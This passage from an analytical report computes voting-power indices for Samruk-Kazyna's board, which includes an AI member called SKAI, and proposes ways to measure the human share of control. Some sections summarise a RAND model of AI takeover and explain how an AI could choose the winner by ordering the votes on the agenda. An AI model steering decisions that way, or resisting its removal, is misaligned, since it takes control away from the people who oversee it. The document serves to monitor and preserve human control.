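| 3, 2, 2; quota 5 | 80 | 72 | 120 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| 3, 2, 2; quota 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1; quota 5 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 59.7 | 68.9 |

The match between 80 and 80.6 comes from averaging over players who were still learning. In the first round, 17 of the 48 groups across all three rules split the points equally among their members. By the last round, only 2 did. Under the veto rule, strong players who struck a deal with one partner got 77 points on average in the first round and 98 in the last. Their earnings rose past the Shapley–Shubik prediction, then levelled off well short of the 120 that the nucleolus predicts. In four-member groups, the strong player earned more than any of the indices predicted.

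The indices did better at predicting the direction of change. Both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices imply that the strong player gains when a fourth member joins and the quota rises from 4 to 5, and that player's earnings rose as predicted. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, showed that such a gain can also arise in a formal model of bargaining over a fixed budget. Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) confirmed the basic findings of Montero and colleagues with new experimental data, and also found that even slight preferences for certain partners changed the players' shares significantly. An organisation that lets AI agents bargain over a budget should therefore expect an index to indicate roughly who gains from a rule change, but not how much, particularly if training has given the agents preferences for certain partners.

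### Can the Shapley–Shubik index measure influence?

Many analysts still quote the Shapley–Shubik index as a general measure of power, perhaps partly because Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other scheme would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover call this claim false. The proof that Shapley and Shubik relied on holds for cooperative games in general but not for simple games alone, and the later proof for simple games needs an extra assumption that nobody has to accept. The story about members lining up in random order also gives the index little support, since Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device".

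As a measure of influence, the index has a more practical weakness. It doesn't reflect changes that affect every member equally. It gives the seven members of Machover's committee the same score under unanimity as under simple majority, although each of them decides the outcome twenty times as often under majority. The scores would also stay the same if a board raised its quota until every member, human or AI, had a veto.

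The Shapley–Shubik index can also understate the power of a dominant member. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, advises against using the index for bodies with a few large shareholders and many small ones, citing the economist Dennis Leech's finding that it tends to underestimate the largest member's actual influence in such bodies. If one member has 20 per cent of the votes, very many tiny holders share the rest and a simple majority decides, the index gives the large member 25 per cent of the power. If the small holders vote independently at random, though, they split almost evenly and the large member decides nearly every vote.

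Defenders of the index reply that it doesn't need a prize. *Power Indices*, a paper comparing the two approaches, shows that both indices can be derived from cooperative game theory, and that both can also be read, without game theory, as the probability of holding a decisive position. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz examine the classification on similar lines in *I-Power and P-Power*. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) expresses the idea as a count of outcomes. A pivotal member can choose between two outcomes and any other member has only one, so the average number of outcomes open to a member is 1 plus the probability of being pivotal. For the person on the committee with two AI systems, the average is 1.75 under the Penrose–Banzhaf assumption about how the others vote and 1.67 under the Shapley–Shubik assumption.

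In *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom*, Einy and Haimanko respond to the objection that the index assumes a fixed total of power. They derive it from the weaker condition that whenever one player gains power, another loses some. This condition is still wrong for influence. When a seven-member committee moves from unanimity to simple majority, all seven members become pivotal more often and nobody loses influence. Accepting the condition already means treating power as something members take from one another.

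The probability argument is harder to dismiss. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the index can measure influence if the voters resemble one another closely enough, and Felsenthal and Machover accept this. They still object that such a score is no longer a priori, because it assumes that the voters behave like clones. That is a lot to assume about a committee of human delegates, but for several AI systems running on the same model, it may be closer to the truth than treating their votes as independent coin tosses.

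## Computing the two indices for a board with an AI member

Although the Penrose–Banzhaf measure suits Samruk-Kazyna's board better, the board has only eight members, so an analyst can compute both indices by hand.

### The two formulas

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a member i is

ψᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of members, and S is any group of members other than i who might vote yes. S may be empty. v(S) equals 1 if S is a winning coalition and 0 otherwise, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The bracket therefore equals 1 if i has a swing and 0 otherwise, and Σ means that the brackets are added up for every possible S. Each of the other n − 1 members votes yes or no, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups, and the formula divides the number of swings by that total.

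The Shapley–Shubik index of the same member is

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of members in S, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! is 24. By convention, 0! is 1. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those s members can line up in s! ways, the members after i in (n − s − 1)! ways, and all n members in n! ways.

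The second bracket is the same in both formulas, so both count the same swings. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives every swing equal weight, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives each swing a weight that depends on how many other members vote yes.

### Scoring the eight members

Suppose all eight members attend and the chair has a casting vote, so the chair's weight is 2, everyone else's is 1 and the quota is 5.

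The seven members other than the chair can vote in 128 ways. The chair is pivotal when 3 or 4 of them vote yes, because the total is then below 5 without the chair's 2 votes and at least 5 with them. There are 35 ways for three of the seven to vote yes and 35 ways for four to do so. The chair is therefore pivotal in 70 of the 128 cases, a score of 0.547.

SKAI has 1 vote, so it is pivotal when the others' yes votes add up to exactly 4. This happens in 15 ways if the chair and two of the other six people vote yes, and in another 15 ways if the chair votes no and four of the six vote yes. SKAI is therefore pivotal in 30 of 128 cases, a score of 0.234. Each of the six people who aren't the chair has the same score.

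The swings add up to 70 + 7 × 30 = 280. Dividing each member's swings by this total gives a normalised Banzhaf index of 25 per cent for the chair and 10.7 per cent for SKAI.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the eight members can line up in 40,320 orders. The chair's yes vote is the one that reaches the quota when the chair is fourth or fifth in line. Those are two of eight equally likely places, so the chair's index is 25 per cent. The other seven members have identical roles and split the remaining 75 per cent equally, so SKAI's index is 10.7 per cent, or 4,320 of the 40,320 orders.

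The two indices agree because of where the swings fall.

| Others voting yes | Possible groups | Weight of each group in the Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Weight of each group in the Shapley–Shubik index | Chair's swings | SKAI's swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/128 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/56 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 1/128 | 1/168 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 1/128 | 1/280 | 35 | 15 |
| 4 | 35 | 1/128 | 1/280 | 35 | 15 |
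| 5 | 21 | 1/128 | 1/168 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/56 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/128 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley–Shubik weights are high for very small and very large groups and low for those in the middle. *Dimensions of Power* plots this pattern for eight players. On this board, every swing occurs when three or four others vote yes, and those two sizes have the same weight. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore its number of swings divided by 280, which is also its normalised Banzhaf index.

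The indices differ if swings occur at coalition sizes with different weights. Napel gives an example with five voters, whose voting weights are 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, and a quota of 51. The largest voter has 45 per cent of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index and 44 per cent on the normalised Banzhaf index. The gap was wider for the committee of one person and two AI systems, where the figures were 66.7 and 60 per cent.

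### What a score of 0.234 means

The score is the probability that SKAI is pivotal, and it also determines the probability that SKAI ends up on the winning side. According to Napel, the second probability is one half plus half the score if every member votes yes or no independently with equal chance. It is 61.7 per cent for SKAI and 77.3 per cent for the chair.

A dummy, a member whose vote never affects the outcome, is still on the winning side in half of all possible divisions. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, count 64 possible divisions of the six-country Council of 1958, and Luxembourg, a dummy, was on the winning side in 32 of them. Penrose therefore subtracted this luck from his measure. If Samruk-Kazyna reported that the board's decisions matched SKAI's vote 60 per cent of the time, that alone wouldn't show that SKAI had any influence.

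The Shapley–Shubik share has a different interpretation that fits decisions about an amount better than yes or no votes. Suppose the board must decide how much to invest in a railway line, and each member has a preferred sum and likes other sums less the further they are from it. When the members are ordered by preferred sum, with the chair counted twice, the middle member's sum can beat every alternative under majority rule. If all orders are equally likely, the chair is in the middle 25 per cent of the time and SKAI 10.7 per cent. Napel describes this interpretation for committees in general. Applying it to SKAI requires the fund to be able to say which sum the system prefers and that it likes other sums less the further they are from that one.

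### What the extra seat does to the people

Without SKAI, the board would follow the same rule as Machover's seven-member committee under simple majority, so each person would score 20/64, or 0.3125. The chair's casting vote would make no difference because seven votes can't tie. The table compares this board with others that have the same or similar members, all with full attendance.

| Board | Chair | Each other person | SKAI |
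|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | None |
| 7 people and SKAI, chair breaks ties | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 7 people and SKAI, no casting vote | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 6 people, chair breaks ties | 0.625 | 0.25 | None |
| 6 people and SKAI | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

Adding SKAI to the seven people raises the chair's score by three quarters and lowers the score of each of the other six by one quarter. The chair now decides all 70 possible ties, and in each of the chair's 70 swings, one of the chair's two possible votes produces a tie. The scores would change in the same way if the eighth member were a person.

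Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this effect the paradox of new members. They found that some existing members can gain power when a body grows, although one would expect all of them to lose some. They showed that this had happened when new states entered the US Electoral College and when new countries joined the Council of the European Community.

Felsenthal and Machover note that Luxembourg gained power in the enlargements of 1973, 1981 and 1995, and attribute this mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. The paradox is more surprising when the existing members' votes stay the same. *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers* (Montero, 2010) describes this form, with the decision rule also held constant.

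The chair's case meets that condition, although the weights of 2 and 1 make this hard to see. If the chair has a weight of 1.5, everyone else has a weight of 1, and a motion passes with more than half of the total weight, the same weights describe both the seven-person board, where the extra half vote never matters, and the eight-member board, where it breaks ties. When SKAI joins, the chair's share of the votes falls from 20 to 17.6 per cent, but the chair's share of the power rises from 14.3 to 25 per cent.

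The direction of the effect depends on whether the number of people is odd or even. Six people can split 3–3, so a chair who breaks ties starts with a score of 0.625. Adding SKAI makes ties impossible, which halves the chair's score and makes the other five people pivotal more often. The paradox still occurs, but it now benefits the ordinary directors.

The fund's board has alternated between the two cases. SKAI effectively took over a departing director's seat, so each remaining person kept their score of 0.3125 from the board of seven. If the chair has a casting vote, the chair's score has since been 0.547 whenever the board had seven people and 0.3125 whenever it had six. Measuring the effect of SKAI's seat by comparing August with October 2025 would show no change for the people who stayed, and would miss that a human director's seat had gone to a machine.

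Without a casting vote, adding SKAI to a seven-person board reduces each person's influence by one eighth. A member of the new board is pivotal only when exactly four of the other seven vote yes, which happens in 35 of 128 cases. All eight members therefore score 0.273, and each has 12.5 per cent of the power on both indices. Until someone checks the charter, SKAI's score could be either 0.273 without a casting vote or 0.234 with one.

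### Larger bodies

A computer can do the same count by brute force. Napel suggests numbering the groups and writing each number in binary, with one digit per member. On a board of eight, the program goes through the numbers from 0 to 255. If the first digit is the chair and the last is SKAI, 10000111 is the group containing the chair, SKAI and two others. The program checks whether the group wins and, if so, which members it needs to win. This works for any simple game, even one without weights, such as a rule requiring both a board majority and the Government's approval.

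Each new member doubles the work. Twenty members form about a million groups, which a laptop can check in seconds, but fifty form more than a thousand trillion. For weighted rules, generating functions avoid most of this work. The analyst writes a factor (1 + xʷ) for each other member, where w is that member's weight, and multiplies the factors together. The number in front of each power of x is then the number of groups with that total weight. For SKAI, the product is

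(1 + x²) × (1 + x)⁶

where the first factor is the chair and the second is the other six people. In the expanded product, the term with x⁴ is 30x⁴, which gives SKAI's 30 swings without listing a single group. The Shapley–Shubik index also needs the size of each group, so the program has to count groups by weight and size together.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, by Matsui and Matsui, describes a calculation of this kind for the US Electoral College, with 51 voters and a quota of 270. It took a few minutes on an ordinary 1990s workstation. The survey also shows that, in general, even finding out whether the smallest member is a dummy is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. The difficulty comes from large weights. The calculation is easy for a committee with single-digit votes, but for a shareholders' meeting with millions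 of shares the program may have to track millions of possible totals.

An analyst can then draw groups at random and estimate a member's score as the fraction of draws in which that member is pivotal. *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) shows that the probability that the estimate from k draws misses the true score by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²), where e is about 2.718. To be 95 per cent sure of an error below 0.01, the analyst needs 18,445 draws, however many members the body has. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the analyst draws random orderings instead. In simulations, Bachrach and colleagues usually got much smaller errors than the formula guarantees. They also proved that no method can do much better for simple games in general, although one might for weighted voting.

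An error of 0.01 matters little for a score like SKAI's, but scores in large bodies are small. In an assembly of 1,001 equal members, Napel's approximation gives each member a score of about 0.025, so an error of 0.01 would be 40 per cent of the score. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many draws, about 1.8 million, which is still practical.

*Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* gives a method for bodies with a few heavy voters and a great many light ones, as many companies have. The method combines exact calculation with an approximation by the mathematician Guillermo Owen.

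Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, also trained a neural network to predict the scores. They generated up to 200,000 artificial games for each training set and estimated the scores in each game from 10,000 random groups. Once trained, the network predicts scores without counting anything, which could help someone who has to score many rules. But it was trained on sampled estimates, so it also learned their errors. It was also less accurate when the number of members differed from the number in its training data.

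The training games also differed from ordinary committees because their rules award points if certain members are present and others absent. Adding a member can therefore lower a group's value, which can't happen in a simple game. Kempinski and Kachman recommend the method for bodies of ten or more, but exact counting is fast well beyond that size, so an organisation with one board to score has no reason to use a learned estimate.

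### Common errors

Analysts often get the quota wrong because its definition varies. Most authors, including Napel, count a coalition as winning if its weight meets the quota, but de Raaij and colleagues require the weight to exceed it. If an analyst enters the eight-member board with a quota of 5 into a program that requires more than 5, the chair's score falls from 0.547 to 0.438 and SKAI's from 0.234 to 0.203. Such a program needs a quota of 4, or of 4.5, which is half the total weight.

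A wrong quota doesn't always change the scores. Without a casting vote, a board of eight equal members needs five votes to pass a motion. If the analyst enters 4 by mistake, each member is pivotal when three of the other seven vote yes, instead of four. Each of these happens in 35 of 128 cases, so the scores are the same even though the program now lets ties pass. The analyst should therefore test a few groups by hand, including a 4–4 split, before trusting the output.

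Weights can also go out of date when someone is absent. The weights of 2 and 1 with a quota of 5 describe the board only when eight members attend. If SKAI is absent and the analyst keeps the same numbers, the program will reject a motion that should pass 4–3 with the chair opposed, and it will give the chair a score of 0.547 instead of 0.3125.

The name "Banzhaf index" is also ambiguous. Matsui and Matsui use it for the probability of being pivotal, while Felsenthal and Machover use it for the normalised share. On the eight-member board, SKAI's index is 0.234 by the first definition and 0.107 by the second. Penrose's original 1946 paper used half the modern measure, so its figures need doubling for comparison with later ones.

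Comparing shares across different rules is another error, as the example of three people and an added AI vote showed. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's normalised index rose, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that all ten existing members had lost influence, Ireland less than most. On Samruk-Kazyna's board the error happens to be harmless, because the scores add up to 2.1875 on the seven-person board and on both versions of the eight-member one. When a board grows from six members to seven, the total changes, and the shares can mislead.

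A member's share of power differs from its probability of deciding a vote. SKAI's share is 10.7 per cent, but under the coin-toss assumption it decides almost one vote in four. The gap widens as the body grows. In Matsui and Matsui's Electoral College calculation, the largest state, with 54 votes, has 10.8 per cent of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index, but its probability of being pivotal is 46.6 per cent.

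## From members' scores to a figure for the human side

Both indices score one member at a time. When all eight members of Samruk-Kazyna's board are present and the chair breaks ties, the chair scores 0.547, and the six other people and SKAI score 0.234 each. To find out how much of the deciding people still do, an auditor has to combine these scores. Adding the seven people's scores gives 1.95, which isn't a probability, because influence doesn't add up across members.

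### Shares, settled votes and blocs

The seven people's normalised shares add up to 89.3 per cent on either index. This figure, the added share, is easy to explain and close to people's 87.5 per cent of the seats. But like all normalised scores, it can mislead when the voting rule changes.

Another figure is how often the human votes alone settle the outcome. Suppose the seven people have voted and SKAI has not. If their yes votes weigh 5 or more, the motion passes whatever SKAI does, and if they weigh 3 or less, it fails. SKAI's vote matters only when they weigh exactly 4, which happens in 30 of the 128 ways seven people can vote. In the other 98, or 76.6 per cent, the people have already settled the outcome. With one AI member, this settled share is 1 minus that member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. With several, the analyst has to count the combinations of human votes that settle the outcome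 however the AI members vote.

In the remaining 23.4 per cent of decisions, SKAI is pivotal, but so is everyone who votes with it, so it doesn't make these decisions by itself. In half of them, SKAI sides with most of the people. The result goes against the human majority only in the other half, which is 30 of the 256 ways the whole board can vote, or 11.7 per cent. Each time, the chair, two other people and SKAI outvote the other four.

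Treating all the people as one bloc gives the highest figure. The bloc has a weight of 8 and the quota is 5, so it can pass or block anything, and SKAI is a dummy. The bloc is pivotal in every vote, so it scores 100 per cent. This score describes what the seven people could do if they agreed.

### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, starts from coalitions instead of individual scores. Its model is meant to track the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. In this theory, a coalition is decisive for one option over another if the group must choose the first whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it, whatever the other members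 want. If the only options are to pass or reject a motion, a coalition that is decisive for passing it is a winning coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says they looked at how many people and how many AI systems the decisive coalitions contain, and at how small changes to the group alter those numbers.

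They describe three ways people lose their place in these coalitions. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people have decision-making roles. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding groups. Under agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide, without needing a vote. Both kinds of membership change happened on Samruk-Kazyna's board on consecutive days in September 2025, when Sharlapayev left and SKAI joined.

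In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a body is from this state. On a board, one group's yes would then be both necessary and sufficient to pass every motion. Each member of that group would have a veto, and everyone outside it would be a dummy.

A board whose chair decides alone meets this condition, and so does a board on which all eight members must agree, although the second rule gives every person a veto. The analyst therefore also has to check who belongs to the remaining coalition to identify who holds the power.

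In the RAND interview, Boudreaux assumes an end state in which AI systems are in control and gives several reasons why people might not be able to reverse it. The AI systems would have to agree to hand back power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Counting coalitions cannot confirm these claims, because they are about institutions. Kazakhstan's Government can remove SKAI without its consent, so the lack of skills is the more realistic worry there. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. The fund could do this by having its directors prepare for a few meetings without the system.

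### Counting coalitions on the board

The eight-member board has 56 minimal winning coalitions. In 35 of them, the chair and three of the other seven members reach the quota of 5 exactly. In the other 21, five members reach it without the chair. Of the 56, 26 contain only people, either the chair with three of the other six people (20 coalitions) or five of those six without the chair (6 coalitions). The other 30 include SKAI and at least one person, because SKAI's one vote can't reach the quota alone.

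| RAND metric | Board of 7 people | 7 people and SKAI, chair breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of winning coalitions | 64, all human | 128, of which 49 are all human and 79 include SKAI |
| Size of minimal coalitions | 35 with four members | 35 with four members, 21 with five |
| Composition of minimal coalitions | All human | 26 all human, 30 with SKAI |

On both boards, the smallest minimal coalition has four members, so tracking only that size would miss SKAI's arrival. The average size of a minimal coalition rises from 4 to 4.4, but the minimum number of people needed to pass a motion falls from four to three, because the chair and two other people can now pass it with SKAI's vote.

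The composition metric can give very different percentages depending on how the analyst calculates it. Only 46.4 per cent of the minimal coalitions are all human, but the average human fraction of a minimal coalition is 87.9 per cent. Boudreaux describes counting the people and AI systems in each coalition, which is closer to the second method.

The lower percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because SKAI belongs to 54 per cent of the minimal coalitions, the same share as each of the six ordinary directors, and the chair belongs to 62.5 per cent. When a majority of the board is enough to pass a motion, any member appears in about half of the minimal coalitions. The count of all-human coalitions is therefore most useful for comparing the same board at different dates.

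### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

Translating the RAND model into a simple game removes every choice among three or more options. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) shows how much this can matter, using a hiring committee with three groups of 6, 5 and 3 members, each with its own ranking of five candidates. The largest group's favourite wins if the job goes to the candidate with the most first choices, the second group's favourite wins a runoff between the top two, and the third group's favourite wins under pairwise votes. Two other common methods could pick the two remaining candidates. The voters and their preferences are the same each time, so a list of winning coalitions for yes-or-no votes could not predict the result.

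Kurz and colleagues extend the Penrose–Banzhaf measure to choices among more than two options. They assume that every combination of rankings is equally likely, replace one member's ranking with another at random and calculate how often the committee's choice changes. They divide that frequency by the frequency for a dictator. With three options, changing a dictator's ranking alters the choice only four times in five, because one of the five other rankings has the same favourite. The result runs from 0 for a dummy, who never affects the choice, to 1 for a dictator. With two options, it equals the ordinary Penrose–Banzhaf measure. A board that chooses among several investments could measure its AI member's power this way.

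Even that score takes the list of options as given, so it can't detect agenda control. Suppose three people must choose between a railway, a port and a road. One ranks them in that order, another ranks them port, road, railway, and the third ranks them road, railway, port. Two of the three prefer the railway to the port, two prefer the port to the road, and two prefer the road to the railway.

An AI system without a vote schedules two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second. If the first vote is between the port and the road, the port wins and then loses to the railway. If it is between the road and the railway, the port is the final winner, and if it is between the railway and the port, the road is the final winner. The system can therefore choose the winner, as long as the people vote for what they prefer. People cast every vote, so the added share, the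 settled share and the bloc score are all 100 per cent.

Leaving an option out is even simpler. If the road is not among the options, the railway beats the port, and the people may not know that a road was possible. To detect this, an organisation needs a record of who drafted the options and which ones they rejected. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests watching other trends, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of task the AI system handles.

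### Adding more AI votes

A useful measure of the human share should fall as AI systems gain votes. The table shows the human share, in per cent, for boards with different numbers of human and AI members. The figures apply when everyone attends, the chair breaks any tie and each AI member votes independently.

| Board | Added share | Settled share | Bloc score | All-human share of minimal coalitions |
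|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 people, 1 AI | 85.7 | 68.8 | 100 | 42.9 |
| 7 people, 1 AI | 89.3 | 76.6 | 100 | 46.4 |
| 7 people, 2 AIs | 77.8 | 45.3 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 7 people, 3 AIs | 73.3 | 35.9 | 100 | 7.6 |
| 7 people, 7 AIs | 53.8 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.03 |

The bloc score fails this test. It stays at 100 per cent with seven AI members, because the people together still have 8 of the 15 votes, counting the chair's casting vote. With an eighth AI member, the AI systems could pass a motion against all seven people, but the bloc score falls only to 99.2 per cent, because eight independent voters are rarely unanimous. If the eight AI systems also voted as a bloc, the people's score would be zero.

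The added share falls slowly. On the board with seven AI members it is still above half, although the human votes settle the outcome only if all seven people agree. The settled share and the count of all-human coalitions fall much faster, and of the two, the settled share is easier to interpret because it is a probability.

The settled share can also change when individual scores do not. When SKAI took over a departing director's seat in September 2025, the remaining people's scores stayed the same, but the settled share fell from 100 to 68.8 per cent. It rose to 76.6 per cent when another person joined in December, returned to 68.8 for four weeks in the spring and has been 76.6 since late April 2026. These figures assume a casting vote and full attendance. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking such changes over time because each step towards losing control may look harmless.

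Under a unanimity rule, however, the settled share is misleading. If all eight members must agree, a single human no defeats a motion, so the people settle the outcome in 127 of the 128 ways they can vote, and the settled share is 99.2 per cent. But nothing can pass without SKAI. The bloc score is 50 per cent, and the only minimal coalition includes SKAI. For boards and approval chains with vetoes, the settled share alone would not show the AI system's strongest power, its veto.

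### When one person gains power

None of these figures falls when power shifts from several people to one. A casting vote shifts influence from the six ordinary directors to the chair, yet it raises the added share from 87.5 to 89.3 per cent, the settled share from 72.7 to 76.6 per cent and the number of all-human minimal coalitions from 21 to 26. If the chair could decide everything alone, all four figures would be 100 per cent, although the other six would be dummies.

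Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total of human power that penalises inequality. They designed it as a goal for AI systems, which would act to keep this total high. It starts with each person's power in bits, a unit that counts choices. Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits, so a sure choice between two outcomes is worth 1 bit. Unreliable outcomes count for less. The total is then

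P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where I is one person's power in bits, Σ adds up the terms for all the people, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the total favours the weakest. A powerful person's term is close to zero, so making that person even more powerful barely changes the total. A powerless person's term is large.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. The total must treat all people alike, it must rise if power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, and adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged. They also show that if everyone has 1 bit and one person loses it, gains by k others, however large, cannot make up for the loss as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this protects a person against gains by one other person. To protect one of Samruk-Kazyna's seven human members against gains by all the other six, ξ would have to be at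 least 2.81.

The formula applies to a single board vote if the two possible goals are that the motion passes and that it fails. Let s be the probability that a person is on the winning side, which is one half plus half their Penrose–Banzhaf measure. With the penalty for unreliability that Heitzig and Potham recommend, but without their discount for delay, the person's power is log₂(2s²) bits. The totals are hard to read, so the table converts each one into an equalised score, the score that seven equal people would each need to produce the same total. The table uses ξ = 1.

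| Board | Average score of the 7 people | Equalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 people | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 7 people and SKAI, no casting vote | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 7 people and SKAI, chair breaks ties | 0.279 | 0.268 |
| 7 people and SKAI, chair decides alone | 0.143 | 0.058 |

The equalised score falls when SKAI joins, and the casting vote lowers it further. The plain average rises with the casting vote, because the chair gains more than the other six lose in total. If ξ is below about 0.18, however, the equalised score also rises with the casting vote. Choosing ξ is therefore a judgement about fairness, and an analyst who uses the formula should state the value chosen.

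The total can also improve when a person is removed, because each person adds a positive term to the sum and the minus sign turns a smaller sum into a higher P. For SKAI's replacement of a director, P rises from −3.02 to −2.80 if the analyst counts only the people still on the board. Counting the departed director as having no influence lowers P to −3.16, so the analyst should keep the same list of people before and after a change. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulty deciding whom to count when their method is applied to large populations, but the same problem arises on a board when one director resigns.

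Their total also leaves out the power of AI systems. They acknowledge that a system pursuing a higher total might gain more power than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They admit that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that every individual should have minimal rights. An analyst also can't simply add the totals for two unrelated decisions when several people are involved, so a board would have to recalculate the total for its whole agenda.

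### Could decide and do decide

A large gap between the bloc score and the settled share means that human control depends on people agreeing with one another. On the board with seven AI members, people could decide everything if they voted together, but if they vote independently, their votes settle the outcome only 1.6 per cent of the time.

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative version of their total that would include the collective power of every group of people. The seven people on the eight-member board can form 127 such groups, and 49 of them can pass a motion without anyone else's help. The smallest of these 49 consist of the chair and three others. The count of 49 is a useful middle figure between the power of one person and that of all seven, because four people can agree on a motion far more easily than seven.

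Even the settled share measures only whether human votes fix the result, not what shaped those votes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis went along with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86 per cent of their analytical decisions. If directors followed SKAI's recommendations that often, the settled share would still be 76.6 per cent.

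### Figures to report together

An organisation should publish the settled share, which describes people voting separately, alongside the bloc score, which describes them acting together. It should also publish the smallest number of people who can pass a motion with the AI system's support, and the highest and lowest human scores, which show whether one person holds most of the influence. The equalised score is optional, since it depends on ξ. The added share is the least useful headline figure, because it stays high when AI members hold half the seats.

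The entry for Samruk-Kazyna's board as elected in April 2026, with everyone present and a casting vote, would list a settled share of 76.6 per cent, a bloc score of 100 per cent, human scores from 0.234 to 0.547 and a minimum of three people to pass a motion. Without a casting vote, the settled share would be 72.7 per cent, every person would score 0.273 and the minimum would be four.

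## Vetoes and approval chains

When all eight members of Samruk-Kazyna's board had to agree, the settled share was 99.2 per cent, even though SKAI could veto any proposal. Approval chains consist largely of such vetoes. A payment, for example, may need a fraud check by an AI system and signatures from a manager and an accountant. In an "and" chain every step, or gate, must approve, while in an "or" chain one approval is enough.

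In Napel's formal definitions, a coalition wins in the meet of two games if it wins in both, and in the join if it wins in at least one. Real chains often mix the two. The rule that requires an AI security scan and approval from at least one of two engineers combines the engineers in a join ("or"), then combines the result with the scan in a meet ("and").

### Coleman's two measures

For such rules it helps to split influence into blocking and passing, as Coleman did. Let W be the number of winning coalitions, ηᵢ (the Greek letter eta) the number of swings of member i, and n the number of members. Then

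power to prevent = ηᵢ / W

power to initiate = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − W)

The power to prevent is the fraction of passing votes that member i could have defeated by voting no. The power to initiate is the fraction of failing votes that i could have passed by voting yes. Both fractions have the same numerator because every swing pairs one winning coalition that contains i with the losing coalition that remains when i leaves. Coleman's third measure, the power of the body to act, is W / 2ⁿ, the probability that a proposal passes if everyone votes at random.

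Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains why researchers made little use of these measures. The two powers are equal when half of all possible combinations of votes pass, and under any rule, rescaling either one to add up to 1 gives the normalised Banzhaf index. Leech still defends the measures because the two powers differ when a rule makes passing harder or easier than failing. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is their harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller of the two.

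On Samruk-Kazyna's board, if the chair breaks ties, 128 of the 256 possible combinations of votes pass, and SKAI's power to prevent and power to initiate are both 0.234. Without a casting vote, only 93 pass. SKAI could block 35 of those 93 by switching its vote to no, so its power to prevent is 0.376. It could pass 35 of the 163 that fail by switching to yes, so its power to initiate is 0.215. The single score of 0.273 doesn't show that SKAI would be better placed to stop decisions than to get them through.

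### One person and one AI system

The smallest chain has one human gate and one AI gate. The table also covers a chain with one human gate and four AI gates.

| Chain | Human share, either index | Person's power to prevent | Person's power to initiate | Body's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person and one AI system, both must approve | 50% | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| One person and one AI system, either can approve | 50% | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
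| One person and four AI systems, all must approve | 20% | 1 | 1/31 | 1/32 |
| One person and four AI systems, any can approve | 20% | 1/31 | 1 | 31/32 |

The person can stop any proposal in the first row but cannot stop one alone in the second, where the AI system's approval is enough. Both indices still give the person 50 per cent in each case, since the two members have identical roles.

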